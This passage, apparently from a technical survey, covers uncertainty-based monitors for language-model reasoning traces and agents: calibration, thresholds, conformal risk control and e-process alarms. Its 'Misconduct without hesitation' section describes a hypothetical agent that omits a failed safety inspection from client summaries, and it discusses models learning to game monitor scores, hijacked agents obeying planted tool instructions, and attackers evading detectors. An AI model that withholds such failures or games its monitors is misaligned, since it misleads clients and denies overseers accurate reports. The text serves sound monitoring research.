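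In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), such training raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence on competition maths problems from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the model became too confident even when it was wrong. The higher average doesn't show that confident errors became more numerous, because the training also made the model more accurate. Similarly, *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out that total entropy may fall during training because the model has stopped making certain errors or because it has lost some correct ways of solving a problem, and the total can't show which.

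In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied the confidence a model states in words. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions or maths problems and measured the calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into ten groups by confidence.

| Trained on | Tested on | Before training | Reward for correctness only | Reward for correctness and calibration |
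|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Maths | Three maths datasets | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Maths | Five other datasets | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.25 |

The correctness-only reward made calibration worse on unfamiliar subjects but better on familiar ones. The improvement seems to come entirely from more correct answers. On HotpotQA the trained model was right 63% of the time, so claiming 100% confidence for every answer would give a calibration error of 0.37, the value in the table. The same calculation gives 0.46 for the other datasets, where it was right 54% of the time. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, which is also what we would expect if it gave every answer the same confidence.

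The last column comes from a reward that also penalises misplaced confidence. If the model states a confidence $q$, and $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, claiming certainty earns an average reward of 0.20, while stating 0.6 earns 0.36. Training with this reward barely reduced accuracy in the subject it covered and raised the AUROC on HotpotQA to 0.69. However, *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) finds that right and wrong answers still cluster at the same few stated confidence values after such training.

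Token probabilities may be more useful to a monitor than these calibration errors suggest. On HotpotQA, the correctness-only model's answer-token probabilities had a calibration error of 0.36 but an AUROC of 0.72. The model was far too confident, but somewhat less so when it was wrong. On maths the AUROC fell to 0.52, close to chance. Damani and colleagues point out that the model has usually reached an answer during its reasoning, so it gives the answer tokens probabilities close to 1.

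### Reasoning disturbed on purpose

An attacker may also cause errors that have little to do with the model's uncertainty. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Safety*, studied four attacks, two that steer a model to a wrong answer and two that make it waste computation. They sort unsafe reasoning into nine types:

- **Reading the problem:** misinterpretation, missing constraints, and wrong translation into symbols.
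- **Carrying out the reasoning:** logical fallacy, calculation error, and inconsistency.
- **Managing the process:** loops, drift away from the task, and premature conclusions.

Human annotators labelled 4,111 traces. In 1,000 ordinary traces on olympiad-level maths, process errors, the third group, made up less than 2% of all errors. Under attack, these errors were much more common, with loops making up 70% of the errors under one attack and drift 61% under another. The researchers therefore regard process errors as strong evidence of an attack, but this probably holds only for short maths solutions, since Cho and colleagues' coding agents looped constantly without any attacker.

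The proposed monitor is an ordinary language model that receives the question, the list of nine types and all the steps so far, and judges the newest step. Wang and colleagues compared four such monitors with SelfCheckGPT, which compares text with other samples, and with a process reward model, a separate model trained to score each reasoning step for correctness. They scored each method by the share of faulty traces in which it located the first faulty step.

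| Method | First faulty step located |
|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 44.4% |
| Process reward model (Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B) | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o as monitor | 73.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b as monitor | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash as monitor | 84.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as monitor | 84.9% |

When the best monitor found the right step, it also identified the right type of error 85% of the time, so it got both right in about 72% of the traces. Its advantage is that a reader who knows the question can see that a trace has changed the subject, while samples that all start from the same misleading text may agree with one another. Calling SelfCheckGPT little better than random guessing is too harsh, since a random guess among ten steps would be right only 10% of the time.

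The comparison tested only one uncertainty signal, SelfCheckGPT, which was designed to detect invented facts, so the results don't rank uncertainty signals in general. The process reward model was trained on maths problems, but some of the attacked traces are answers to reading-comprehension questions. The language-model monitors also had the same list of error types that the annotators used. The size of the test is unclear because the paper gives a total of 450 traces but lists 50 from each of five sources, which would make 250.

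More importantly for an operator, the scoring covers only faulty traces, so it gives no false alarm rate for sound ones. To locate the first faulty step, a monitor must pass the steps before it, but this requirement only weakly limits false alarms. If the fault is always in the fifth step, a monitor that wrongly flags 4% of sound steps can still locate it 85% of the time. The same monitor would flag more than half of sound 20-step traces if its mistakes were independent. Wang and colleagues leave to future work both false alarms on sound reasoning and attackers who adapt to the monitor.

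### Misconduct without hesitation

Suppose an agent has to summarise 20 safety inspections for a client. Nineteen passed and one valve failed. Training rewarded the agent more for summaries that pleased clients, and it now routinely leaves out failures. Every sampled summary omits the valve, so the agreement rate is 100% and the semantic entropy is zero. Token entropy rises only where there are several ways to phrase a sentence, as it would in an honest summary. The excess-surprisal test doesn't flag the omission either.

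An honest agent might appear more uncertain than a dishonest one. If it considers in its trace how prominently to mention the valve and whether to recommend a shutdown, the trace's entropy rises and its samples differ. An alarm based on uncertainty would then flag the honest summary and pass the dishonest one.

An agent isn't always certain when it misbehaves, and resampling can expose one that only sometimes omits the valve. The thought experiment shows that these signals can miss misconduct completely, but not how often they would. The studies of wrong answers can't establish the rate either, because misconduct need not involve a mistake.

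A monitor that reads the trace might find a sentence about keeping the valve from the client. It might also find nothing, because a written trace may not reflect the computation behind the answer.

Changes to the model can also stop a signal from working. If developers reward traces that score well on a monitor, the model may learn to reason better, or it may learn only to produce high-scoring traces. Training only for correctness can weaken uncertainty signals unintentionally. Somebody could also weaken them deliberately, and Chakrabarti acknowledges that a signal that locates confident falsehoods could in principle help to produce them. An operator who relies on such a score therefore has to test it again after each round of training, using errors confirmed by other means. For the inspection agent, that means comparing its summaries with the inspection log, which records the failed valve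 regardless of what the agent writes.

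## Setting a threshold for a finished trace

Suppose a monitor gives each finished trace one anomaly score, such as its peak entropy or 1 minus the agreement rate. If the operator lowers the threshold, the monitor catches more faulty traces but also flags more sound ones.

The table shows this trade-off for an imaginary score with an AUROC of 0.80. Scores for sound and faulty traces are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and faulty traces score 1.19 higher on average.

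| Threshold, in standard deviations above the sound mean | False alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1% | 13% |
| 1.64 | 5% | 32% |
| 0.84 | 20% | 64% |
| 0 | 50% | 88% |

At a 5% false alarm rate, this monitor misses two thirds of the faults despite its AUROC of 0.80. Real scores aren't normally distributed, so their AUROC doesn't determine the detection rate at a given false alarm rate. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) reports both measures for a score based on how many words a model's sampled answers share. For a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the AUROC was 0.89 on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, and 0.87 on TriviaQA. At a 10% false alarm rate, the same score detected 66% of the faults on CoQA and 30% on TriviaQA.

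An average detection rate can also hide poor detection of one kind of fault. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model produce content it would normally refuse. Some detectors had a high AUROC for a family of jailbreaks but caught few of them at a low false alarm rate. The researchers therefore recommend reporting each family's detection rate separately, at a stated false alarm rate.

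### Base rates

The number of correct alarms also depends on how common faults are. Suppose a monitor with a 5% false alarm rate and a 60% detection rate scores 10,000 traces.

| | 1% of traces faulty | 30% of traces faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty traces | 100 | 3,000 |
| True alarms | 60 | 1,800 |
| False alarms | 495 | 350 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 11% | 84% |

The last row is the precision. If $\pi$ is the share of faulty traces, $D$ the detection rate and $F$ the false alarm rate, then

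$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}$$

If 1% of traces were faulty and the monitor detected 60% of them, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.6% for half the alarms to be correct. A model may well get 30% of hard maths problems wrong, but misconduct is presumably much rarer. A monitor that detected both equally well could therefore be useful for finding wrong answers but nearly useless for finding misconduct.

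*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examines this problem for agents that obey instructions planted in the output of their tools. It reviews eleven evaluations of detectors that read agent traces. In the test sets that mixed normal and abnormal traces, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the traces, depending on the set, and no evaluation varied that share.

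They then tested a classifier based on counts of the tools an agent calls and ten features of its behaviour, such as the length of the run. Its AUROC was 0.879, but if 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be only 7.6%, or about twelve false alarms for every true one. The false alarm rate was therefore about a quarter of the detection rate, so its precision would be 80% on a test set where half the sessions were attacks.

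Precision also depends on the share of harmless sessions that are hard to tell from attacks. Changing only this share moved precision between 3.9% and 11.7%. An operator whose agents often do unusual but legitimate work can therefore expect more false alarms than in a benchmark.

### From a fixed cut-off to a quantile

The simplest rule is a fixed cut-off, such as flagging every trace whose mean entropy exceeds 1 nat. This doesn't guarantee any particular false alarm rate, which could be 1% for one model and 40% for another.

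A second rule flags scores more than a set number of standard deviations from the normal mean. Sun and colleagues use it in their monitor for search agents, which flags a step if its residual is more than two standard deviations from zero. They tried other multiples and found that the agents answered the most questions correctly with a multiple of about two. Because they tuned for the accuracy of the complete system, we can infer little from this result about the false alarm rate.

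If the residuals of successful steps followed a normal curve, 4.6% of them would lie more than two standard deviations from the mean. Without that assumption, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that the share is at most 25%. The shape of the distribution matters even more at higher thresholds. A threshold three standard deviations above the mean flags 0.13% of sound traces under a normal curve but 1.8% under an exponential one. Entropy cannot fall below zero and sometimes rises very high, so the distribution of an entropy score may well be closer to the exponential.

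A quantile rule requires no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. The operator collects traces known to be sound, sorts their scores, and sets the threshold so that, for example, 5% of them exceed it. Yeh and colleagues apply this rule to individual steps of agent runs. They also tried flagging the three highest-scoring steps of each run, which found 71% of the faulty steps, compared with 48% for the quantile rule. However, only 32% of the steps flagged this way were faulty, compared with 44% for the quantile rule. The top-three rule would also flag three steps in every successful run, so it can locate a fault in a failed run but can't detect whether a run has failed.

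A quantile from a small sample is unreliable. Suppose the operator has 20 sound traces and sets the threshold at the second-highest score, so that one of the 20, or 5%, exceeds it. A new sound trace is equally likely to take any of the 21 possible ranks, and it exceeds the threshold if it takes one of the top two. The expected false alarm rate is therefore 2/21, or 9.5%, almost twice the intended 5%.

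### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control corrects for this. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use it to limit the false alarm rate of a monitor to a chosen target $\alpha$. Let $\hat R(\tau)$ be the share of $n$ sound calibration traces that score above the threshold $\tau$. The rule takes the lowest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\tau) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

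With 199 sound traces, of which $k$ are flagged, the left side is $(k+1)/200$. A target of 5% therefore allows at most 9 false alarms among the calibration traces, and the threshold is the tenth-highest score. The added 1 counts the new trace. The new trace is flagged only if it ranks in the top ten of all 200, which happens with probability 10/200, or exactly 5%, if there are no ties.

The formula also sets the minimum number of sound traces the operator needs, which is 19 for a 5% target and 99 for a 1% target. With fewer, no threshold satisfies the condition, and the monitor can never raise an alarm.

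The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets that the operator might have drawn. In the example with 199 traces, the false alarm rate for any one set will usually be between about 2% and 8%, and it exceeds 5% for 46% of sets. Schirmer and colleagues also describe a stricter version, which keeps the rate below the target for all but a chosen share of calibration sets. With 199 traces and 95% confidence, an exact binomial calculation allows only 4 false alarms among the calibration traces, compared with 9 for the average version. The resulting threshold is higher and misses more faults, so the stricter version makes most sense when there are many calibration traces or when exceeding the target would cause serious problems.

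Neither version of the guarantee ensures that any faulty traces are detected. Random scores would satisfy it while flagging 5% of faulty traces, the same rate as for sound ones.

The number of faults the monitor catches depends on the score. Schirmer and colleagues tested this on maths solutions from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, which solved 26% of the problems. Their monitor applies a threshold to every step, so it flags a finished trace if the worst step crosses the threshold. At a false alarm rate of about 30%, scores from a process reward model detected more than 90% of the wrong solutions. The lowest token log-probability in each step, which takes almost no computation, detected about half.

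### When new traces differ from the calibration traces

The rank argument assumes that the new trace and the calibration traces are exchangeable, meaning that if all 200 sound traces were shuffled, nobody could tell which one was new. A change in the model, prompt or task can break this assumption.

Tehabsim and colleagues measured what happens when it fails. They set a threshold for a 5% false alarm rate using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and applied it to harmless prompts that real users had written. One detector, which compares a prompt's hidden states with those of reference prompts, flagged between 12% and 27% of the user prompts, depending on the language model. A moderate shift in scores could produce such rates. If sound scores follow a normal curve, raising their mean by half a standard deviation increases the false alarm rate from 5% to 13%, and raising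 it by a full standard deviation increases the rate to 26%.

These detectors score prompts, but thresholds for reasoning traces have the same weakness:

- **Model.** Training that rewards only correct answers can make a model much more confident, as *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* found. A threshold set before that training would raise far fewer alarms afterwards, including alarms for real faults.
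- **Prompt.** If a new prompt asks for alternative solutions, the model may write longer traces with more open choices. A threshold on peak entropy would then flag more of them, even if every answer were right.
- **Task.** An agent that starts to use unfamiliar tools may look anomalous simply because the calibration runs never included those tools.

Abbasi and colleagues tested the last case by reducing the share of calls to tools that had appeared in training. Below about 50%, the detectors' ranking reversed because unknown tools produced inputs the detectors had never been trained on. Hiding some tool names during training largely removed the reversal, but the thresholds still did not carry over reliably.

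Recalibration restores the false alarm rate if the operator can collect sound traces from the new conditions, but it can't help a detector that no longer separates faulty traces from sound ones. Detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained on a synthetic benchmark, AgentDrift, had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52 on recorded runs from another benchmark, AgentDojo. One of them used a method that reached 0.996 when trained and tested on AgentDojo, so the runs contained a usable signal that the detector had not learned from AgentDrift. A language model that judged whether each action served the user's request, without training on either benchmark, reached 0.930. Its own decision rule would still raise about nine false alarms for each true one at a 2% attack rate.

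The guarantee still holds if the number or kind of faults changes. If attacks become ten times as common, the monitor still flags 5% of sound traces, and a larger share of its alarms will be correct. If the faults change in kind, however, the detection rate may fall sharply. An attacker can exploit this by finding a method that produces low scores, and the false alarm rate would not change.

Mislabelled calibration traces cause a less obvious problem, because they can make the threshold too high. Suppose that 10 of the 199 traces labelled sound are actually faulty and have the ten highest scores. The threshold is then the lowest of those ten scores, which is above the score of every sound trace. The monitor will raise very few false alarms, but it will also miss any fault that scores below the threshold.

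### The Calibrated Entropy Score

*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) combines two scores, the mean and the maximum token entropy, instead of the single score used so far. It treats detection as a hypothesis test, with the null hypothesis that the entropies in a new answer come from the same distribution as those in correct answers.

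Their method first pools the token entropies of all correct answers in a calibration set. Let $\hat F_0(z)$ be the share of these entropies that are no greater than $z$. If a new answer has a mean entropy of $\bar h$ and a maximum of $h_{\max}$, its Calibrated Entropy Score is

$$\mathrm{CES} = \sqrt{\hat F_0(\bar h)\cdot \hat F_0(h_{\max})}$$

Suppose 80% of the pooled entropies are no greater than the new answer's mean and 98% are no greater than its maximum. The score is then the square root of 0.8 × 0.98, or 0.89. The method flags the answer if the score exceeds a threshold.

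An operator would still have to set the threshold from the scores of complete sound answers, for example with conformal risk control. $\hat F_0$ describes single tokens, while the score uses the mean and maximum over a whole answer, so a score of 0.95 does not correspond to a 5% false alarm rate.

Villani and colleagues prove an upper bound on the false alarm rate that shrinks exponentially as answers get longer, provided that the token entropies are independent. In practice the bound is very loose. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a threshold that corresponds to a mean entropy 0.2 nats above normal, the bound is 94% for an answer of 100 tokens. It falls to 5% only at about 5,200 tokens, while the experiments limited answers to 128 or 256 tokens.

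The experiments covered ten models and eight question-answering datasets, with 500 greedily decoded answers for each of the 80 combinations. Another language model labelled each answer correct or wrong. The entropy distributions of the two groups differed significantly in 72 combinations, but the differences were small. In the median case, the two cumulative curves were at most 0.10 apart.

The new score improved only slightly on older ones. The table shows the average AUROC over the eight datasets and the result for GSM8K, whose questions require the most reasoning. Length-normalised entropy averages uncertainty over the tokens without using the maximum.

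| Score | Llama 3 8B, average | Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | GPT-4o mini, average | GPT-4o mini, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated Entropy Score | 0.665 | 0.685 | 0.678 | 0.669 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.660 | 0.668 | 0.674 | 0.682 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.637 | 0.525 | 0.578 | 0.536 |

The comparison with semantic entropy is more impressive, because that method needs several samples per question and the Calibrated Entropy Score needs only one. Semantic entropy's weak result on GSM8K may come from grouping whole worked solutions instead of final answers.

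Villani and colleagues built the reference from the same 500 answers they used for testing, and they report AUROCs without testing any threshold on new data. The experiments therefore don't show whether the test keeps false alarms at a chosen rate. A version with a reference built from all the answers, right and wrong, did equally well, because AUROC depends only on how the answers rank, and a different reference changes the values of $\hat F_0$ but hardly affects the ranking.

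On long reasoning traces, the maximum term $\hat F_0(h_{\max})$ would probably no longer distinguish between traces, and the ranking would depend on the mean alone. If token entropies in a sound answer are independent, the term's average value for $m$ tokens is $m/(m+1)$, which is 0.95 for 20 tokens and 0.9998 for 5,000.

### Testing several detectors at once

An operator who doesn't know which score will work best could compute several and raise an alarm if any looks abnormal, but this increases the false alarm rate. Four independent scores, each with a 10% false alarm rate, would together flag 34% of sound traces.

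Li and colleagues use a multiple-testing rule to prevent this. They first convert each score to a conformal p-value, which measures how unusual it would be among sound cases. If a new question has a score of $t$ and the calibration set contains $n$ questions that the model answers soundly, the p-value is

$$q = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge t\}}{1 + n}$$

where $s_i$ are the calibration scores. If 29 of 999 calibration questions score at least as high as the new one, its p-value is 30/1,000, or 0.03.

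The rule then sorts the p-values of the $K$ detectors from smallest to largest and compares the $j$-th with its own limit:

$$q_{(j)} \le \frac{\alpha}{(1+\eta)\sum_{i=1}^{K} 1/i}\cdot\frac{j}{K}$$

Here $\eta$ is a small safety margin for the finite calibration set. With four detectors, a 10% target and no margin, the limits are 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048. One very unusual score or several moderately unusual ones can raise an alarm. For example, p-values of 0.03, 0.03, 0.035 and 0.20 would raise one because the third is below the third limit, 0.036, even though none is below 0.012. The sum in the denominator keeps the rule valid even if the detectors are correlated, as they usually are when they use the same samples.

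Li and colleagues combined four scores: semantic entropy, a variant of it that groups answers differently, a score based on answer similarity, and the word-overlap score from the start of this section. They sampled 20 answers per question from each of four models. The table gives detection rates at a 10% false alarm rate.

| Dataset and model | Best single score | Worst single score | Combination |
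|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA, Llama 2 13B | 71% | 57% | 71% |
| CoQA, Mistral 7B | 61% | 40% | 57% |
| CoQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 51% | 65% |
| CoQA, DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 73% | 55% | 68% |
| TriviaQA, Llama 2 13B | 85% | 30% | 86% |
| TriviaQA, Mistral 7B | 85% | 45% | 82% |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 87% | 57% | 88% |
| TriviaQA, DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 90% | 45% | 91% |

The combination rarely beats the best single score by much, but it avoids the worst results. The word-overlap score was the best for two of the models on CoQA but the worst for all four on TriviaQA, so an operator who picked it after testing only on CoQA would have chosen the worst score for TriviaQA.

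Li and colleagues adjusted the limits by experiment until the false alarm rate in these results was 10%. The rate does not come from the theorem, which they acknowledge needs more than their usual 1,000 calibration questions. An operator who did the same would need further labelled traces to check the result.

The study's definition of a fault also inflates the detection rates. A question counts as sound only if at least 18 of the 20 answers share enough words with the reference answer. If 14 answers are right and six are wrong in different ways, the question counts as faulty, even though a majority vote would give the right answer. The label therefore partly reflects disagreement between answers, and all four scores measure that disagreement.

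Word overlap is a questionable way to mark answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared labels based on word overlap with labels from a language model. For a Llama model, switching to the language model's labels lowered the average AUROC of one detector, Eigenscore, from 0.763 to 0.686 and raised that of semantic entropy from 0.751 to 0.760, reversing their ranking. Labeling also affects a threshold, because its false alarm rate depends on which calibration traces were judged sound.

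### Which error to limit

The operator can limit missed faults instead of false alarms. The conformal risk control formula is the same, except that it counts misses among faulty calibration traces. With 199 faulty traces and a 5% target, the threshold may miss at most nine of them. This can cause many false alarms. For the imaginary score with an AUROC of 0.80, detecting 95% of the faults means flagging about two thirds of the sound traces.

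Faulty traces are also harder to collect than sound ones, and they have to resemble future faults. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) calibrates its thresholds on about 600 false answers per dataset. In one dataset, the false answers came from swapping answers between questions. A guarantee calibrated on swapped answers may not cover a model's own mistakes, which are usually more plausible. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) also limits misses, with a method designed for cases where the mix of subpopulations changes after calibration.

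The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In the earlier example, the imaginary score was applied to 10,000 traces, of which 100 were faulty. If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a missed fault does 10, the strictest of the four thresholds is best, with a total harm of about 970. The total without a monitor would be 1,000, so the monitor is barely worth running. If a missed fault does 50 units of harm, the threshold with a 20% false alarm rate is best, with a total of about 3,800, compared with 5,000 without a monitor. A missed arithmetic slip in a homework helper and a missed data theft by an agent therefore need very different thresholds, even if the scores behave identically.

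### What an alarm should trigger

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system handles flagged answers. If it withholds them all, each false alarm deprives the user of a correct answer. *Peeking Inside LLMs* (2026), a study of legal classification, measures this trade-off by net gain, which is the number of wrong answers withheld or corrected minus the number of right answers withheld or made wrong, divided by the total number of answers. In the base-rate example, withholding every flagged answer gives a net gain of −4.4% when 1% of traces are faulty and +14.5% when 30% are. Net gain gives equal weight to withholding a right answer and preventing a wrong one, so it suits a question-answering service better than an agent that could do serious harm.

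Sampling again only makes the user wait longer, and it can help with errors that vary between samples. But it weakens the monitor if the system keeps sampling until a trace passes. Suppose a model always produces a faulty trace for some question, and the monitor has a 60% chance of detecting each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the first three traces passes is $1 - 0.6^3$, or 78%, compared with 40% for a single trace. The system should therefore limit the number of attempts and treat repeated alarms on one question as evidence of a fault.

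Flagged traces can also be sent to a stronger verifier that would take too much compute to run on everything. In Sun and colleagues' system, an alarm starts the slower monitor that consults past runs. This added 3% to 7% to the running time, compared with 12% to 22% for a critic that checked every step. Their strongest agent's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of search tasks, rose from 51% to 62%. It reached only 57% when they removed the uncertainty of the retrieved documents from the alarm, so the choice of alarm contributed to the gain.

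A second stage can also reduce false alarms when faults are rare. Suppose a verifier confirms 90% of the true alarms and clears 90% of the false ones. The 60 true and 495 false alarms in the base-rate example become 54 true and about 50 false. The verifier can't catch the 40 faults that never triggered an alarm. Some of these may be confident errors that no threshold on the score could separate from sound traces.

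A person can then read the roughly 100 traces that remain. If there is only time for 50, the operator can raise the threshold until about 50 remain. This fixes the workload, and the error rates depend on the resulting threshold. When misconduct is suspected, the system should save the original trace and the agent's action log before it samples again. The reviewer needs both because a clean second attempt doesn't undo what the agent did in the first, such as making a payment.

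## Raising an alarm while the trace is still being written

A monitor that scores only finished traces can't stop an agent from making a payment halfway through the trace. It also lets a model generate thousands of tokens for a solution that went wrong in the first paragraph. To prevent this, the monitor has to check its score after every step and raise an alarm as soon as the score crosses the threshold. Each check is another chance to flag a sound trace by mistake, so a threshold chosen for a single check will raise too many false alarms over fifty checks.

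### How false alarms accumulate

Suppose each step of a sound trace has a 1% chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the other steps. The chance that at least one of 50 steps crosses it is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39\%$$

For a trace of 200 steps, the chance is 87%.

In practice, the scores within a trace are rarely independent. A trace that looks bad at step 10 usually looks bad at step 11 too, so many of the threshold crossings fall on the same few traces. If all 50 scores always moved together, the false alarm rate would stay at 1%, compared with 39% if they were independent. An operator seldom knows where the true rate lies between the two.

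The simplest correction divides the target false-alarm rate by the number of checks. For a 5% target and 50 checks, each check may flag 0.1% of sound traces. This works however the scores depend on each other, because the chance of at least one false alarm never exceeds the sum of the chances at each check. But the operator has to know the maximum number of checks in advance, and if the scores are strongly correlated, the threshold is much stricter than necessary.

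### Calibrating on the worst score of each trace

A trace triggers an alarm at some step exactly when its worst score crosses the threshold. The operator can therefore set the threshold using only the worst score from each sound calibration trace. The worst score reflects the length of the trace and any correlation between its steps, so the method needs no assumptions about either. Conformal risk control works on these scores just as it does on finished traces.

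Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, use its stricter version, in which the false alarm rate may exceed the target $\alpha$ for a share $\delta$ of calibration sets. The number of sound traces $n$ must satisfy

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

If both error levels are 5%, the calibration set needs at least 59 sound traces. The strictest available threshold is the worst score in the set. It fails to keep the false-alarm rate below 5% only if all $n$ traces come from the better-scoring 95% of sound traces. The probability of this is $0.95^n$, which first drops below 5% at $n = 59$. With fewer traces, no threshold meets the target, so the monitor can never raise an alarm. A 1% target with the same confidence requires 299 traces.

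At the minimum sample size of 59 traces, the guarantee makes the monitor miss faults that a looser threshold would have caught. A sound new trace triggers an alarm only if it scores worse than all 59, which happens in one case out of 60. The average false alarm rate is therefore 1.7%, well below the permitted 5%.

A single threshold also raises more false alarms on long traces than on short ones. Suppose that 90% of sound traces have 10 steps, 10% have 100 steps, and every step is equally likely to cross the threshold, independently of the others. A threshold with an overall false alarm rate of 5% would flag about 3% of the short traces and 25% of the long ones. An operator whose agents do a few very long jobs could find that most of the alarms on those jobs are false, even though the guarantee on the overall rate holds.

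### Accumulating evidence with an e-process

The worst score ignores everything else in the trace. Ten slightly suspicious steps count for no more than one, although together they may be strong evidence of a fault. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore combine all the scores so far into a likelihood ratio. They released the method, also called E-valuator, in December 2025 and revised it in May 2026. If $s_1, \dots, s_t$ are the scores of the first $t$ steps, the ratio is

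$$M_t = \frac{p_{\text{faulty}}(s_1,\dots,s_t)}{p_{\text{sound}}(s_1,\dots,s_t)}$$

A ratio of 8 means the score history is eight times as likely in a faulty trace as in a sound one. The ratio starts at 1, before there are any scores.

The ratio averages 1 over sound traces after every step. The average is the sum, over all possible histories, of each history's ratio multiplied by its probability in sound traces. Each product equals the history's probability in faulty traces, and those probabilities add up to 1. A non-negative quantity with this property is an e-process, a running measure of evidence whose average cannot exceed 1 if nothing is wrong, even if someone chooses when to stop the process.

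Ville's inequality turns this property into a threshold:

$$P(M_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ at any step}) \le \alpha \quad \text{for sound traces}$$

For an $\alpha$ of 5%, the threshold is 20. Freezing the ratio the first time it reaches 20 leaves its average over sound traces at 1. Because the ratio is never negative, the average would exceed 20 × 0.05 = 1 if more than 5% of sound traces reached 20. So at most 5% of them can reach the threshold. This holds for any number of steps, so the operator doesn't need to know the number in advance.

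Suppose each score, given the scores before it, is twice as likely under failure as without it. The likelihood ratio starts at 1 and doubles at each step, to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The monitor raises the alarm at the fifth step, even though no single score was remarkable.

Real faulty traces also contain high scores. Suppose a verifier gives a low score to 60% of the steps in faulty traces and 30% of the steps in sound ones, independently at each step. A low score then doubles the likelihood ratio, and a high score multiplies it by 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. If every other score is low, one high score after the first two steps delays the alarm from the fifth step to the seventh. In a faulty trace, the logarithm of the ratio rises by an average of 0.19 per step, which is the KL divergence between the two score distributions. It has to reach ln 20, or about 3.0, so a typical alarm would take about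 16 steps. Many worked solutions are shorter than that, so a threshold of 20 is very hard to reach in them.

In faulty traces, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio grows at least as fast on average as that of any other e-process. The likelihood ratio is therefore the best choice in theory, but computing it requires knowing both distributions exactly.

### Learning the ratio

In practice nobody knows the two distributions, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the ratio from labelled traces. By Bayes' rule,

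$$M_t = \frac{P(\text{faulty} \mid s_1,\dots,s_t)}{P(\text{sound} \mid s_1,\dots,s_t)} \cdot \frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{faulty})}$$

The first factor comes from a logistic regression that uses all the scores so far to predict whether the final answer will be wrong. The program trains a separate regression for each step. The second factor comes from the share of faulty traces in the calibration data. If 40% of those traces are faulty and the regression for step 3 gives a new trace an 80% chance of failing, the estimated ratio is (0.8/0.2) × (0.6/0.4), or 6.

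The regression for step 30 is trained only on traces with at least 30 steps. If faulty traces tend to be longer, reaching step 30 raises the estimated ratio, whatever the scores. Trace length is legitimate evidence, but it could account for part of the method's success. None of the four methods that Sadhuka and colleagues compare with the method uses the number of steps alone, so the comparison doesn't show how much length contributes.

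Estimation weakens the exact guarantee because the average of an estimated ratio over sound traces may exceed 1. If the estimate can be up to twice the true ratio, an estimated 20 may correspond to a true ratio of only 10, and Ville's inequality allows 10% of sound traces to reach that. The final version of E-valuator therefore drops the threshold of 20 and uses half of the calibration data to learn the ratio and the other half to set a worst-score threshold for it. The e-process now serves only as a well-designed score, and the guarantee no longer relies on Ville's inequality. The guarantee holds however bad the estimate is, although a bad estimate will detect few faults.

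### Results on six datasets

Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on three agents. Two of them use tools. Aviary answered GSM8K and HotpotQA questions, and OctoTools answered MedQA questions. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, reasoned step by step through MATH, AIME and MMLU-Pro. Claude Haiku 3.5 scored the tool-using agents after each action by stating a probability of success, and a process reward model scored Sonnet's steps. A trace counted as faulty if its final answer was wrong. The scores were not very informative, with AUROCs from 0.59 on MMLU-Pro to 0.70 on MedQA.

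E-valuator kept the false alarm rate below the target on all six datasets. A variant uses Ville's threshold, $1/\alpha$, until the last step, where it uses a lower, random threshold. This variant exceeded the target on four of the datasets, probably because of errors in the estimated ratio. The table gives the results for HotpotQA with a target of 40%.

| Method | False alarm rate | Detection rate |
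|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score, flagged below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, Ville's threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, worst-score threshold (E-valuator) | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier's score, worst-score threshold | 12% | 36% |

The last two rows are hard to compare directly because their false alarm rates differ so much. But the first and last rows use the same score with different thresholds. An operator who chose between those thresholds at random, in the right proportion, could get a false alarm rate of 31% and a detection rate of about 55%. E-valuator's detection rate of 78% is much higher, so combining the scores seems to help. The high target for the false alarm rate is a limitation, since few operators would accept flagging a third of all sound traces.

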